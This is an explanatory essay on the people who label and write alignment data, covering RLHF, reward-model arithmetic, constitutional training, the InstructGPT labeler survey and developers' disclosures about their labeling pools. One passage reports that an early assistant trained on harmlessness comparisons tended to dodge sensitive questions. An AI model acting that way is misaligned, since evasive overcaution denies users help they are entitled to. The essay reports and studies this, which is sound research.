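# Who Labels and Writes Alignment Data, and How Their Makeup Shapes Language Models

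## How labelers and authors shape a chat model

Developers use alignment data to shape a language model's behavior after its first and largest round of training. The data includes example answers for the model to imitate, judgments that one output is better than another, and written rules of conduct. Much of it comes from people, often working in small groups. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to produce the data for InstructGPT, whose training method became the standard starting point for chat models.

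Labelers rate, rank or flag outputs that a model has already produced, while authors write text that goes into training, such as example prompts, example answers or the rules themselves. One person can do both jobs, as OpenAI's contractors did, although the company called them all labelers. Authors can add what a model's outputs leave out. If every candidate answer to a question about weddings assumes a church, a labeler can rank the answers but can't write one that assumes a temple. All the labelers or authors whose work enters one dataset make up its pool.

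### From base model to chat model

Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a base model and a chat model on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and an internet gambling law. The chat model, Tülu 3 405B, answered in two sentences and stopped. A base model has already learned a great deal about how people live and argue before any labeler starts work, so pretraining could also explain any cultural leaning found later.

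The next stage is supervised training on demonstrations, which are example answers to prompts that authors write for the model to imitate. The developer trains the model to predict each answer token by token. OpenAI used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage. Some came from customers, and contractors wrote others because few customers were then sending the base model prompts that looked like instructions. Authors influence the model very directly at this stage, because it learns to reproduce their phrasing, their idea of a suitable length and their sense of what needs a warning.

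In the third stage, labelers judge answers, which is quicker than writing them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. Ranking four outputs produces six preference comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each, so nobody knows whether a second person would have agreed with most of them. Lambert also points out that the preferred answer need not be good, only better than the alternatives shown.

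The developer then trains a reward model on these comparisons. Given a prompt and an answer, the reward model returns a single score that predicts how much the labelers would like the answer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chat model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts and no human labels in this stage, since the reward model scores every answer in the labelers' place. Because the reward model predicts the labelers' preferences imperfectly, developers add a penalty that keeps the chat model from drifting too far from where it started. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

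A small group of people has a lot of influence over the model under this arrangement. For the largest InstructGPT model, supervised training and reinforcement learning together used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. Yet labelers preferred its outputs to those of its base model, GPT-3, 85% of the time. OpenAI hired these labelers, so the figure reflects how far the model moved toward their taste, but not whether other people share it.

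### The reward model's rule

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcomes of paired contests. Each answer has a score, r, and the chance that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the percentage, so a score means something only in comparison with another score for the same prompt.

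The score gap between A and B is the natural logarithm of the odds that labelers prefer A to B. If they prefer A 73% of the time, the odds are 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.7, and the gap is ln 2.7, or about 1. Training finds such gaps for thousands of prompts at once by adjusting the reward model to make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula has no term for who made each choice. In an invented example, four fifths of the judgments come from people who prefer A 80% of the time, and one fifth from people who prefer A 45% of the time. The pool as a whole prefers A 73% of the time (0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.45), and the gap is about 1. If the two groups swap shares of the work, the pool's preference for A falls to 52% and the gap to 0.08, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

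Reinforcement learning can then exaggerate the result. Training usually aims to maximize the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, where a number called β sets the penalty's strength. The exact solution multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). With a gap of 1 and a β of 1, a chat model that started with even odds would produce A 73% of the time, in line with the pool. With a β of 0.1, the odds would be about 22,000 to 1. Real training runs stop well short of the exact solution, so this is a limit rather than a forecast. Still, the model can end up producing A almost every time even though 27% of labelers preferred B.

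### From many labelers to a few authors

RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human preference labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tried to do without them for one purpose, making a model harmless. They wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and had a language model apply it.

The method has two steps. In the first, a model that already follows instructions answers a prompt designed to provoke something harmful, such as a request for help hacking a neighbor's wifi. The researchers prompt it to criticize its own answer against a principle and rewrite the answer, then repeat this with other principles. The rewritten answers serve as demonstrations, though no person wrote them. In the second step, a model produces two answers to each prompt. Another model receives both, along with one principle drawn at random from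 a set of 16, and the probabilities it assigns to the two answers become the label. The reward model and reinforcement learning then work as before.

This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, so each principle governed about 11,400 of them on average. An odd phrase in a principle therefore affects thousands of comparisons, while a labeler's odd opinion about politeness affects only the items that labeler sees. Human labelers still supplied 135,296 comparisons on helpfulness, and crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the provoking prompts.

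Under one of the principles, the labeling model picks the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The principle doesn't define politeness, so the model relies on what it learned about the word in earlier training. The labels therefore depend on both the authors' wording and the model's interpretation of it. Bai and colleagues wrote that they had picked the principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redo the job.

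Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and a lot of bias. The claim about AI feedback fits the arithmetic above. The claim about human data needs a qualification when the pool of labelers is small or its members are alike. Collecting more judgments averages out carelessness and personal quirks, but not an outlook that everyone in the pool shares.

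Developers have since taken the approach much further. When Anthropic announced a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training conversations, responses and rankings of responses. The company wrote the constitution with feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave.

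Human labelers still do some of this work. According to Lambert, model-written demonstrations have largely replaced human ones except on the hardest problems. Tülu 3 was trained on about a million examples, most of them synthetic. Some came from GPT-4o, so a model can indirectly pick up another company's labeling choices. For preference comparisons, AI feedback seems to give comparable results in academic work, but the leading companies still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. For mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers, developers now run reinforcement learning against an automatic check, which doesn't depend on labelers' opinions. That probably leaves human judgment concentrated on tone, advice and contested questions, where labelers' backgrounds are most likely to make a difference.

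### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

Developers often describe RLHF as training on "human preferences" without specifying whose. Ouyang and colleagues were unusually specific, writing that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" rather than to "human values" more broadly. Their fuller answer has four parts, each a separate way a culture can influence a model.

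The labelers are an obvious influence on the model, since they wrote the demonstrations and ranked the outputs. They were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They were also working for pay and needed the client's approval, so their answers may differ from what they would say at home.

The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this division as a general one, in which annotators' standpoints affect their judgments but project managers and clients often decide which values take priority. Anthropic's experience suggests that instructions can have a large effect. Its researchers had asked crowdworkers to choose the more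 harmless response, and the resulting assistant tended to dodge sensitive questions. When Bai and colleagues later told evaluators to prefer answers that engaged and explained, the measured harmlessness gap between two of their models was much smaller. They suspected the new instruction was the reason, but they had also switched to a different supplier of workers in the meantime, so the comparison doesn't isolate the instruction's effect.

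Customers also influenced the model, because their prompts determined what it was trained on. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English. A customer's aims can also differ from those of the people who use the product. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a business that wants to maximize the time people spend on its platform. Labelers could not see where a prompt came from or who would read the answer, so they had to guess the intention behind the prompt.

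The last route is the choice of who gets access. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which biased the customer base toward the employees' networks. This choice affects the model through the prompts, but a company can change it without changing anything else.

Changing the labelers can fix little by itself. If OpenAI had replaced its contractors with a representative sample of the world's adults, the new labelers would still have read the same instructions and judged answers to the same customers' prompts. A constitution reduces the labelers' influence and increases that of whoever writes the rules. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that their labelers, researchers or customers were the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to train one system to everyone's preferences at once.

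Judging a pool of labelers means finding out who was in it and whether its makeup affected the model. Lambert lists versions of both questions among the field's open problems. Records can answer the first, if the developer kept and published them. The second requires comparisons between people, and then between models. Labelers from different backgrounds may give the same ratings once they have read the same instructions. If their ratings do differ, a user could notice the difference only if it remains after the reward model averages the ratings and after reinforcement learning.

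## Reading the InstructGPT labeler report

The best-known public record of who trained a chat model is a table in the appendix to the InstructGPT paper. Ouyang and colleagues sent their labelers a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 answered. Reading the table properly takes some simple arithmetic, and the same steps work on any other developer's figures.

### From percentages to people

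OpenAI's table gives only percentages, which makes a small group look larger than it was. One person in 19 is 5.3%, and one in 18 is 5.6%, so the percentages can be converted back to numbers of people. The age figures of 26.3%, 47.4%, 10.5%, 10.5% and 5.3% match 5, 9, 2, 2 and 1 people out of 19. The gender figures only work for 18 people, so one respondent probably skipped that question. The numbers of people in the table below are reconstructed from the percentages, not taken from OpenAI's own counts.

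| Question | Published figure, with number of people | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Filipino 22% (4); Bangladeshi 22% (4); American 17% (3); Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean 5% each (1 each) | 18 |
| Ethnicity | Southeast Asian 52.6% (10); White / Caucasian 31.6% (6); Latinx 15.8% (3); Black / of African descent 10.5% (2); East Asian 5.3% (1); Middle Eastern 0%; Indigenous / Native American / Alaskan Native 0% | 19 |
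| Age | 18–24 26.3% (5); 25–34 47.4% (9); 35–44 10.5% (2); 45–54 10.5% (2); 55–64 5.3% (1); 65 and over 0% | 19 |
| Gender | Male 50.0% (9); female 44.4% (8); nonbinary / other 5.6% (1) | 18 |
| Highest education | Less than high school 0%; high school 10.5% (2); undergraduate degree 52.6% (10); master's degree 36.8% (7); doctorate 0% | 19 |

The nationality percentages seem to be based on 18 people rather than 19. Figures of 22%, 22% and 17% match 4, 4 and 3 people out of 18, whereas out of 19 they would have been 21%, 21% and 16%. OpenAI printed 5% for each of the other seven countries, although one person in 18 is 5.6%. Rounding those seven figures down would explain this, and also why the nationality percentages add up to only 96%. The ethnicity percentages add up to 116%, or 22 choices from 19 people, so some respondents must have chosen more than one option.

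The table's percentages describe only 19 people, so a single extra reply could have moved most of them by several points. One respondent is Zimbabwean, the only African nationality in the table, and one is from India, a country of 1.4 billion people. Ouyang and colleagues describe the labelers as quite young, with 75% under 35, which comes to 14 people. Education is the most lopsided row, with 17 of the 19 holding a university degree.

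The table also reports each trait separately, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the Filipino labelers were mostly women, or whether the Americans were the older ones. In a group of 19, publishing such combinations would have identified people and broken the promise of anonymity, so the omission is due more to the team's small size than to a lapse by the researchers.

### The people who did not answer

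Eighteen of the roughly 40 people on the team gave a nationality, so about 22 did not. Four of the 18 were Filipino, so the Filipino share of the team could be anywhere from 10% (4 people), if none of the other 22 were Filipino, to 65% (26 people), if all of them were. The range for Bangladeshis is the same, and for Americans it is about 8% to 63%. A nationality that is absent from the table, such as Kenyan, could account for as much as 55% of the team.

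The rule behind these numbers works for any survey with missing answers:

- lower bound = people who gave the answer / everyone in the pool
- upper bound = (people who gave the answer + people who gave none) / everyone in the pool

The distance between the bounds always equals the share of people whose answers are missing, here 22 of 40, or 55 percentage points. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces this approach to work by Manski in 1989. The approach makes no assumption about the missing answers and reports only what the available data establish. The bounds are also approximate because OpenAI gives the team size as "about 40". With a team of 38 or 42, the upper bound for Filipinos would be 63% or 67%, respectively.

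A confidence interval would be narrower than the range of 10% to 65%, but it accounts only for random variation in who answered. It assumes that the 18 respondents were a random sample of the team, so that a Filipino labeler was as likely to answer as anyone else. For 4 people out of 18, the usual 95% interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 9% to 45%. The formula assumes a huge population, and correcting for the fact that the survey reached almost half of a small one narrows the interval to roughly 11% to 39%.

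These 18 labelers chose to answer, though, so they aren't a random sample of the team. Suppose the team had 13 Filipinos, of whom 4 answered (31%), and 27 others, of whom 14 answered (52%). Filipinos would then have made up about a third of the team. If it instead had 5 Filipinos, of whom 4 answered (80%), and 35 others, of whom 14 answered (40%), they would have made up an eighth. Both cases would produce the table that OpenAI published, and the uneven response rates could have ordinary causes. Perhaps people hired through one agency got more reminders, or some had already left the project.

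More answers would not narrow the bounds unless the response rate also rose. If 1,800 people in a team of 4,000 had answered and 22% of them were Filipino, the confidence interval would shrink to about 20% to 24%. The bounds would stay at 10% and 65%, because 55% of the team would still not have answered.

There is slight evidence that the people who answered were not typical. OpenAI sent a job satisfaction survey along with the demographic one, and 19 people returned that too. All 19 were glad they had done the task, 15 of them strongly, and nobody disagreed that the pay was fair. We can't tell from the survey whether the whole team was that happy or whether unhappy labelers ignored the request.

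According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on incomplete surveys in 1953 and gave them up because the results were often so conservative. That is a fair complaint about the 65% upper bound, which requires all 22 people who didn't answer to have been Filipino. Adding a modest assumption, and stating it, gives a more useful range. If Filipinos were between half and twice as likely as their colleagues to answer, they made up between 12.5% and 36% of the team. Readers who find a factor of two too generous or too strict can change it and redo the calculation.

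The better remedy is to get more people to answer. *Mintaka* (2022) describes a dataset of questions that 516 crowdworkers helped write. The researchers offered each of them $1.25 to fill in an anonymous demographic survey, and 400 did. Of those, 58% were men, so men made up between 45% and 67% of all the writers. That range is less than half as wide as OpenAI's, and the payments totaled $500. The money may not have been the only reason so many answered, but offering it is a cheap thing to try.

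### An option missing from the form

Ouyang and colleagues summarize the survey by writing that their labelers "mostly come from the US or Southeast Asia", but the nationality row alone doesn't support this. Three Americans and four Filipinos make up 7 of the 18 people who gave a nationality, or 39%. In the ethnicity row, 10 of the 19 respondents chose "Southeast Asian", but at least five of them must have held a nationality from outside Southeast Asia, because only the four Filipinos reported a Southeast Asian nationality and only one respondent left nationality blank.

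The most likely explanation is the form's list of ethnicities, which had no entry for South Asians, the group that includes most people from Bangladesh and India. It apparently had no "other" entry either, since the table prints even the options nobody chose and doesn't show one. Four Bangladeshis and one Indian had to choose something, and "Southeast Asian" was the closest option. Their total of five also matches the discrepancy exactly. This is an inference, and other combinations are possible, for instance if some of the Americans had Vietnamese or Indonesian parents. Still, the summary seems to depend on counting the Bangladeshis as Southeast Asian, since "the US or Southeast Asia" then covers 11 of 18 people, a majority.

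OpenAI might have had another basis for the claim. Elsewhere in the paper, Ouyang and colleagues write of people *living in* the United States or Southeast Asia. The published table doesn't list country of residence, so that statement may rest on hiring records. The table doesn't rule out that some of the Bangladeshis lived in Malaysia or Thailand.

An earlier OpenAI survey suggests that the form affects the answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which describes training models to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, reports the answers of 21 labelers. Its table has a row for people whose ethnic identity wasn't on the list, and two people chose it. The InstructGPT table doesn't have that row, but it has one for Black respondents, which the earlier table lacked. The earlier figures are also consistent with six Filipinos but only five people who called themselves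 Southeast Asian, so at least one Filipino chose a different label. In the InstructGPT survey, by contrast, the Southeast Asian category probably included people from elsewhere.

Five of the 18 were Bangladeshi or Indian, one more than the number of Filipinos, but a reader who saw only the sentence about Southeast Asia would expect no South Asians. That could mislead anyone using the summary to guess what the labelers had in common. Most Bangladeshis are Muslim and most Filipinos are Catholic, so the two groups might well rank a model's answers differently on a question about marriage or alcohol. The published table doesn't cover religion, politics or first language, so it is also little help in predicting such differences.

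### Counting work instead of heads

Even a complete table would count each labeler once, whether that person supplied ten labels or ten thousand. The effective number of labelers corrects for this. Write s₁, s₂ and so on for each person's share of the work, so that the shares add up to 1. Then:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If four people each do a quarter of the work, the answer is 1 / (4 × 0.0625), which is 4. If one of them does 70% and the others 10% each, it falls to 1 / (0.49 + 0.03), or about 1.9, so the work is about as concentrated as if two people had split it equally. Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament without giving tiny ones full weight.

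Anthropic has published enough about one of its pools to try this out. In 2022 the company hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States for red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) explain that the workers tried to get a chat model to produce offensive or dangerous text and, at each turn, chose the more harmful of two responses. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on the workers' own sense of it. It then trained a reward model on some of those choices, so it matters a good deal who the workers were.

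About 50 of roughly 300 workers produced about 80% of the 38,961 attacks. If the work was even within each group, each of the 50 did 1.6% of it and each of the other 250 did 0.08%:

- the 50 busiest workers: 50 × 0.016² = 0.0128
- the other 250: 250 × 0.0008² = 0.00016
- effective number: 1 / (0.0128 + 0.00016) ≈ 77

Busy workers made about 620 attacks each on average, and the others about 30. The paper also gives the busy group as 15% of the participants, which makes the effective number about 76 instead of 77. Both figures are upper limits because they assume equal shares within each group, and the true shares were surely less even.

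Squaring the shares makes it possible to estimate how much individual labelers' quirks affect the pool's average. Suppose labelers differ in some leaning, such as a preference for longer answers, with a standard deviation of σ. The pool's average leaning, weighted by work, then typically differs from the average of the population it came from by about σ divided by the square root of the effective number. That is 0.06σ for 300 labelers doing equal work and 0.11σ for an effective number of 77, so the concentration of work roughly doubled the influence of individual quirks.

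Ganguli and colleagues noticed some of these quirks. A few workers used templates, repeatedly asking for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for a given group. The crowdsourcing platform paid by the task, so workers could earn more by finding a quick formula. The researchers reran their main comparison, of how hard different models were to attack, with a correction for the busiest workers, and the results barely changed. That is reassuring about the comparison, but it doesn't settle whether the reward model learned 50 people's idea of harm.

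OpenAI's figures for another project suggest an even smaller effective group. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a model that answered questions by searching the web and was trained on the work of 56 contractors. The top five supplied around half of the data. If shares were equal within the top five and among the other 51, the effective number of contractors would be about 18. If one of the top five supplied 30% of all the data and the other four supplied 5% each, it would be below 10.

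Ouyang and colleagues did not report how much of the InstructGPT work each labeler did. If the work was as concentrated as WebGPT's, a team of 40 would have had an effective size of 17 or 18. Without these shares, the nationality table is even less informative, because the four Filipinos among its 18 respondents could have produced most of the labels or hardly any. OpenAI's researchers kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with contractors who were doing the task full time. Someone who has ranked thousands of answers and discussed the hard ones with the researchers probably applies the instructions more consistently than a newcomer does.

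The formula treats people as independent, so an effective number is best read as an upper limit on the variety in a pool. Members of a pool usually resemble each other, and OpenAI had screened its applicants for agreement with its own researchers. Suppose the leanings of any two labelers correlate at 0.1, a mild resemblance that might come from living in the same country. The pool then represents a wider population only as well as 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/77), or about 9, unrelated people would. Hiring more people from the same source could not raise that figure above 10.

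### How easily a model recognizes one person's work

This would matter little if individual habits were too faint for a model to learn. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested whether models learn them, using three language-understanding datasets that crowdworkers had written rather than labeled. For CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, the workers wrote multiple-choice questions. For MNLI, they were given a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. The published shares of the five busiest writers give an upper limit on each dataset's effective number of writers, assuming the others each wrote equal amounts.

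| Dataset | People | Work done by the busiest | Effective number, at most | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | top 5: 70% | 10 | Geva and colleagues |
| OpenBookQA | 84 | top 5: 53% | 12 | Geva and colleagues |
| WebGPT | 56 | top 5: about 50% | 18 | *WebGPT* |
| MNLI | 380 | top 5: 22% | 67 | Geva and colleagues |
| Anthropic red team | about 300 | top 50: about 80% | 77 | Ganguli and colleagues |

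Geva and colleagues first trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict who wrote an example from its text alone, choosing among the five most prolific authors and "other". They measured its performance with F1, which reaches 1 when the model identifies all of an author's examples and attributes no one else's to that author. On CommonsenseQA, the scores for the top five authors ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. On OpenBookQA, the score was 0.8 for the most prolific author, who had written 24% of the questions. On MNLI, where the writing was spread more widely among authors, every score was below 0.5.

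The model could also use that information. When the researchers put each author's ID number next to the example, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, though that gain could be chance (p = 0.12). An author's ID is irrelevant to a science question, but it helps a model that has learned how that person tends to write right and wrong answers.

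In the most telling test, Geva and colleagues kept some authors' questions out of training altogether. On OpenBookQA, they did this with five small groups of occasional authors, and accuracy on those authors' questions was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. To check whether some authors simply write harder questions, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of the questions by each of the busiest authors into the training data and tested the model on the rest. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. Difficulty alone would not explain that gain, so the model must have been learning the authors' habits. The same step made little difference on MNLI, which the researchers attributed to the dataset's size and its more even spread of work among authors.

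BERT is tiny by current standards, and these datasets were not alignment data. The finding applies most naturally to demonstrations, because choosing between two answers reveals much less about a labeler than writing one. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied an intermediate case, in which four labelers each judged the same pairs of sentences and wrote a short explanation of every judgment.

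Chen and colleagues converted each label and explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. They removed the part that reflected the sentence pair, then trained a classifier to identify which of the four people had written the annotation. It was right 57.3% of the time from one annotation and 96.4% from the average of 50 by the same person, compared with 25% for guessing. A single annotation mostly reflects the item, but averaging across many items makes the labeler's repeated habits easier to detect. A prolific labeler's output gives a model far more than 50 examples of those habits to train on. The researchers also trained small language models to imitate each labeler, using preference comparisons in which another labeler's answer to the same item was the rejected one. This made the imitations easier to recognize. Four people is a very small sample, however,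 and much of what distinguishes them is probably prose style.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) found that ratings alone also show patterns specific to each rater, and that these are stronger than any demographic pattern. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to predict how a given person would rate a given text. Its design resembled that of a reward model. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

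Demographic details improved the predictions a little, and each rater's ID number improved them a lot. Adding the details to the ID number gave almost no further improvement. The details were practically useless for raters who weren't in the training data, where they should have helped most. This is because they mainly helped with raters whose combination of traits was unique in the data. If a dataset has only one Black woman aged 60 to 64 with a master's degree, her demographic details identify her just as an ID number would.

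So even a perfect demographic table is a poor guide to how any one labeler will judge an answer. For a small pool with a few dominant workers, a list of how much each person labeled may be more informative than a list of nationalities. Background may still have an effect, however. Two groups can differ on average while overlapping so much that group membership barely helps to predict an individual's judgments, and the model used only four broad traits, which did not include nationality. To look for an average difference, a developer must be able to link each person's background to their work. Ganguli and colleagues could not, because they had collected the demographic data anonymously.

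### Questions to put to any report

1. How many people were in the pool, how many received the survey, and how many answered each question?
2. What do the percentages come to in people? If they fit no whole number, did some respondents skip the question or choose two answers?
3. What are the lowest and highest values the main figure could take if the missing people were all alike?
4. Could everyone likely to be in the pool find an accurate option on the form, and does the written summary match the rows?
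5. What share of the work did the five or ten busiest people do, and what effective number does that imply?
6. Can the developer connect backgrounds with labels internally, even if it publishes only totals?
7. Did anyone test the model on examples or judgments from people who contributed nothing to its training?

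## Comparing what developers disclose about their labelers

InstructGPT's survey was one of several that developers published between 2020 and 2022. OpenAI had already surveyed the people who judged its summaries. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described the workers behind an early Anthropic chat assistant, and *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described those behind Google's chatbot of the same name. DeepMind gave figures for the people who rated Sparrow, a chatbot that could look up evidence on the web.

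### Eight pools from 2020 to 2022

In the table, a "degree" is whatever each developer's form counted as one.

| Pool | People and survey answers | Recruitment channel | Location and education | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization | 21 answered | Upwork, Scale AI, Lionbridge | 45% American, 30% Filipino; 86% with a degree | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |
| WebGPT | 56 people | Upwork (10), Surge AI (46) | Usually with a degree | *WebGPT* |
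| InstructGPT | 19 of about 40 answered | Upwork, Scale AI | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American; 89% with a degree | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Anthropic, regular workers | 28 of about 30 answered | Upwork and Mechanical Turk, about half each | Mechanical Turk half in the US; 71% with a degree | Bai, Jones and colleagues |
| Anthropic, red team | 115 of 324 answered | Mechanical Turk (307), Upwork (17) | US; 64% with a degree | Ganguli and colleagues |
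| LaMDA, conversation writers | 86% of 106 volunteers answered; also 20 crowdworkers | Google employees and crowdworkers | US; 91% with a degree | Thoppilan and colleagues |
| LaMDA, safety raters | 116 people | A vendor | US; 77% with a degree | Thoppilan and colleagues |
| Sparrow | Percentages only | A crowdsourcing platform | UK; 100% with a degree | DeepMind |

Degree holders are a clear majority of labelers wherever a developer gave a percentage. Ganguli and colleagues put degree holders at 32.9% of the US population. The size of the gap depends partly on how each developer's form grouped degrees. Google counted two-year associate degrees with bachelor's degrees, so LaMDA's 77% would probably be lower on OpenAI's form, which asked about undergraduate degrees. Sparrow's figure is 100% because DeepMind admitted only native English speakers living in the UK who had at least an undergraduate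 degree. Its survey found that 30% also had a graduate degree and 4% a doctorate.

Sparrow's UK raters were 81% white, compared with about 82% of people in England and Wales in the 2021 census. DeepMind could truthfully have called the pool representative by ethnicity, even though the pool's entry rule excluded most British adults.

The makeup of OpenAI's labeling teams seems to have changed between projects. In the summarization survey, 9 of the 20 people who gave a nationality were American and 6 were Filipino. In the InstructGPT survey, 3 of 18 were American and 4 were Bangladeshi, a nationality absent from the earlier table. The change may be smaller than it looks, because if both surveys had drawn at random from identical teams, a gap this wide in the American share would still occur about 9% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The summarization paper describes its labelers as "more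 likely to be White and American", though neither group was a majority (9 of 21 were white).

For WebGPT, OpenAI published a survey of contractors' views on the job itself, including whether they enjoyed it and thought the pay was fair. OpenAI sent it only to people who had completed at least 32 tasks, so it missed anyone who quit early. Three rounds produced 41 sets of answers, which could have come from as few as 14 people. The 10 Upwork contractors supplied about a quarter of the data, and each did about one and a half times as much on average as a contractor from Surge AI.

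### Whose work a survey describes

Anthropic's larger survey is less informative about its pool than the smaller one, because a much lower share of the workers answered it. In the smaller survey, 19 of the 28 regular workers who answered were white. Only about two people didn't answer, so the white share of the whole group was between 63% and 70%. In the larger survey, which covered the red team, 94 of the 115 who answered were white, but 209 people didn't answer and one preferred not to give an ethnicity. The white share of the whole team could have been anywhere from 29% to 94%.

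Even the survey of regular workers doesn't account for how much work each person did. About half of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and that half usually supplied 80% to 85% of the group's weekly comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues explain that these workers opted in to more tasks, and that being paid per task encouraged them to hold quicker conversations. Upwork's workers could be paid by the hour. If the work was spread evenly within each half, the effective number of labelers was about 21.

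The published table combines workers from both platforms, so the makeup of the busier one is unknown. If the 28 respondents were split evenly between the platforms, white workers supplied about 47% of the comparisons if all nine respondents who weren't white came from Mechanical Turk, and about 89% if all nine came from Upwork. Both scenarios are consistent with the reported figure of 68% white respondents. A separate table for each platform would have narrowed this range considerably, but with only about 14 people in each, individuals would have been easier to recognize.

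Anthropic limited its Mechanical Turk workers, who were half of the group and did most of the work, to the United States on the basis of spot checks. It had tried workers from other countries, and the checks suggested that their data was considerably worse. The researchers acknowledged that they hadn't studied this systematically.

Both Anthropic papers report survey answers from the same 115 people, labeled "general workers" in one and "red team members" in the other. The company's surveys therefore cover 143 people, not the 258 you get by counting that group twice. The 115 probably exclude the red team's 17 Upwork workers, since Bai, Jones and colleagues describe the general workers as coming only from Mechanical Turk.

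The red team's ethnicity figures probably understate how over-represented white people were. Ganguli and colleagues thought the over-representation was slight, at 79% compared with 75.8% of the US population, though their table gives 81.7%. The larger problem is that the two percentages come from different questions. Anthropic's form listed "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish" alongside "White or Caucasian", and the answers add up to exactly 115, the number of respondents, so each person apparently picked one. The Census Bureau asks about Hispanic origin separately, and its 75.8% includes white Hispanics. Non-Hispanic white people made up about 59% of the population.

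White people were therefore overrepresented on the red team by between 6 and 22 percentage points, depending on how many white Hispanic workers chose "White". Only one of the 115 chose the Hispanic option, though nearly a fifth of the country's population is Hispanic. The form, the platform or differences in who answered could explain this, but the table doesn't show which.

Another problem is that one project can have several pools of workers, as Google's records for LaMDA show. The people who held conversations with LaMDA were 62% white and 13% Black, and 56% of them were aged 25 to 34. Among the safety raters, who judged its replies, 41% were white, 27% were Black and 34% were in that age group. When Thoppilan and colleagues write of "a demographically diverse set of crowdworkers", they mean the safety raters, not the conversation writers, some of whom were Google employees. Neither of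 Google's demographic tables covers the workers, five per reply, who judged whether replies were sensible, specific and interesting.

Privacy protections also made the LaMDA figures less accurate. Google separated the survey answers from participants' identities, so volunteers who came to several sessions count more than once. The 20 crowdworkers who held conversations got a slightly different form, which had no nonbinary option and allowed only one ethnicity. The percentages are accurate enough to show that the two pools differed, but a gap of two or three points would mean little.

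A survey describes a labeler pool at one moment, but a project may run for months. Bai, Jones and colleagues warn that their mix of workers changed along the way. OpenAI's summarization project had a partial check for this. Most batches included some comparisons between a human-written summary and one from the same fixed model, and the researchers tracked how often labelers preferred each. The rate stayed the same, within noise. A large change in labelers' taste would have shown up in this rate, though the mix of people could still have changed without affecting it.

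### Ranking answers, filtering text and other jobs

The makeup of a labeler pool can affect a model only through the work its members did, and accounts of "the people who trained the chatbot" often mix several jobs. InstructGPT's labelers ranked answers, for instance, while LaMDA's safety raters checked replies against a list of rules on topics such as dangerous advice, slurs and conspiracy theories. Three raters checked each reply, and Google counted it as safe if at least two of them found no violation of each rule. Google then trained LaMDA to predict these judgments.

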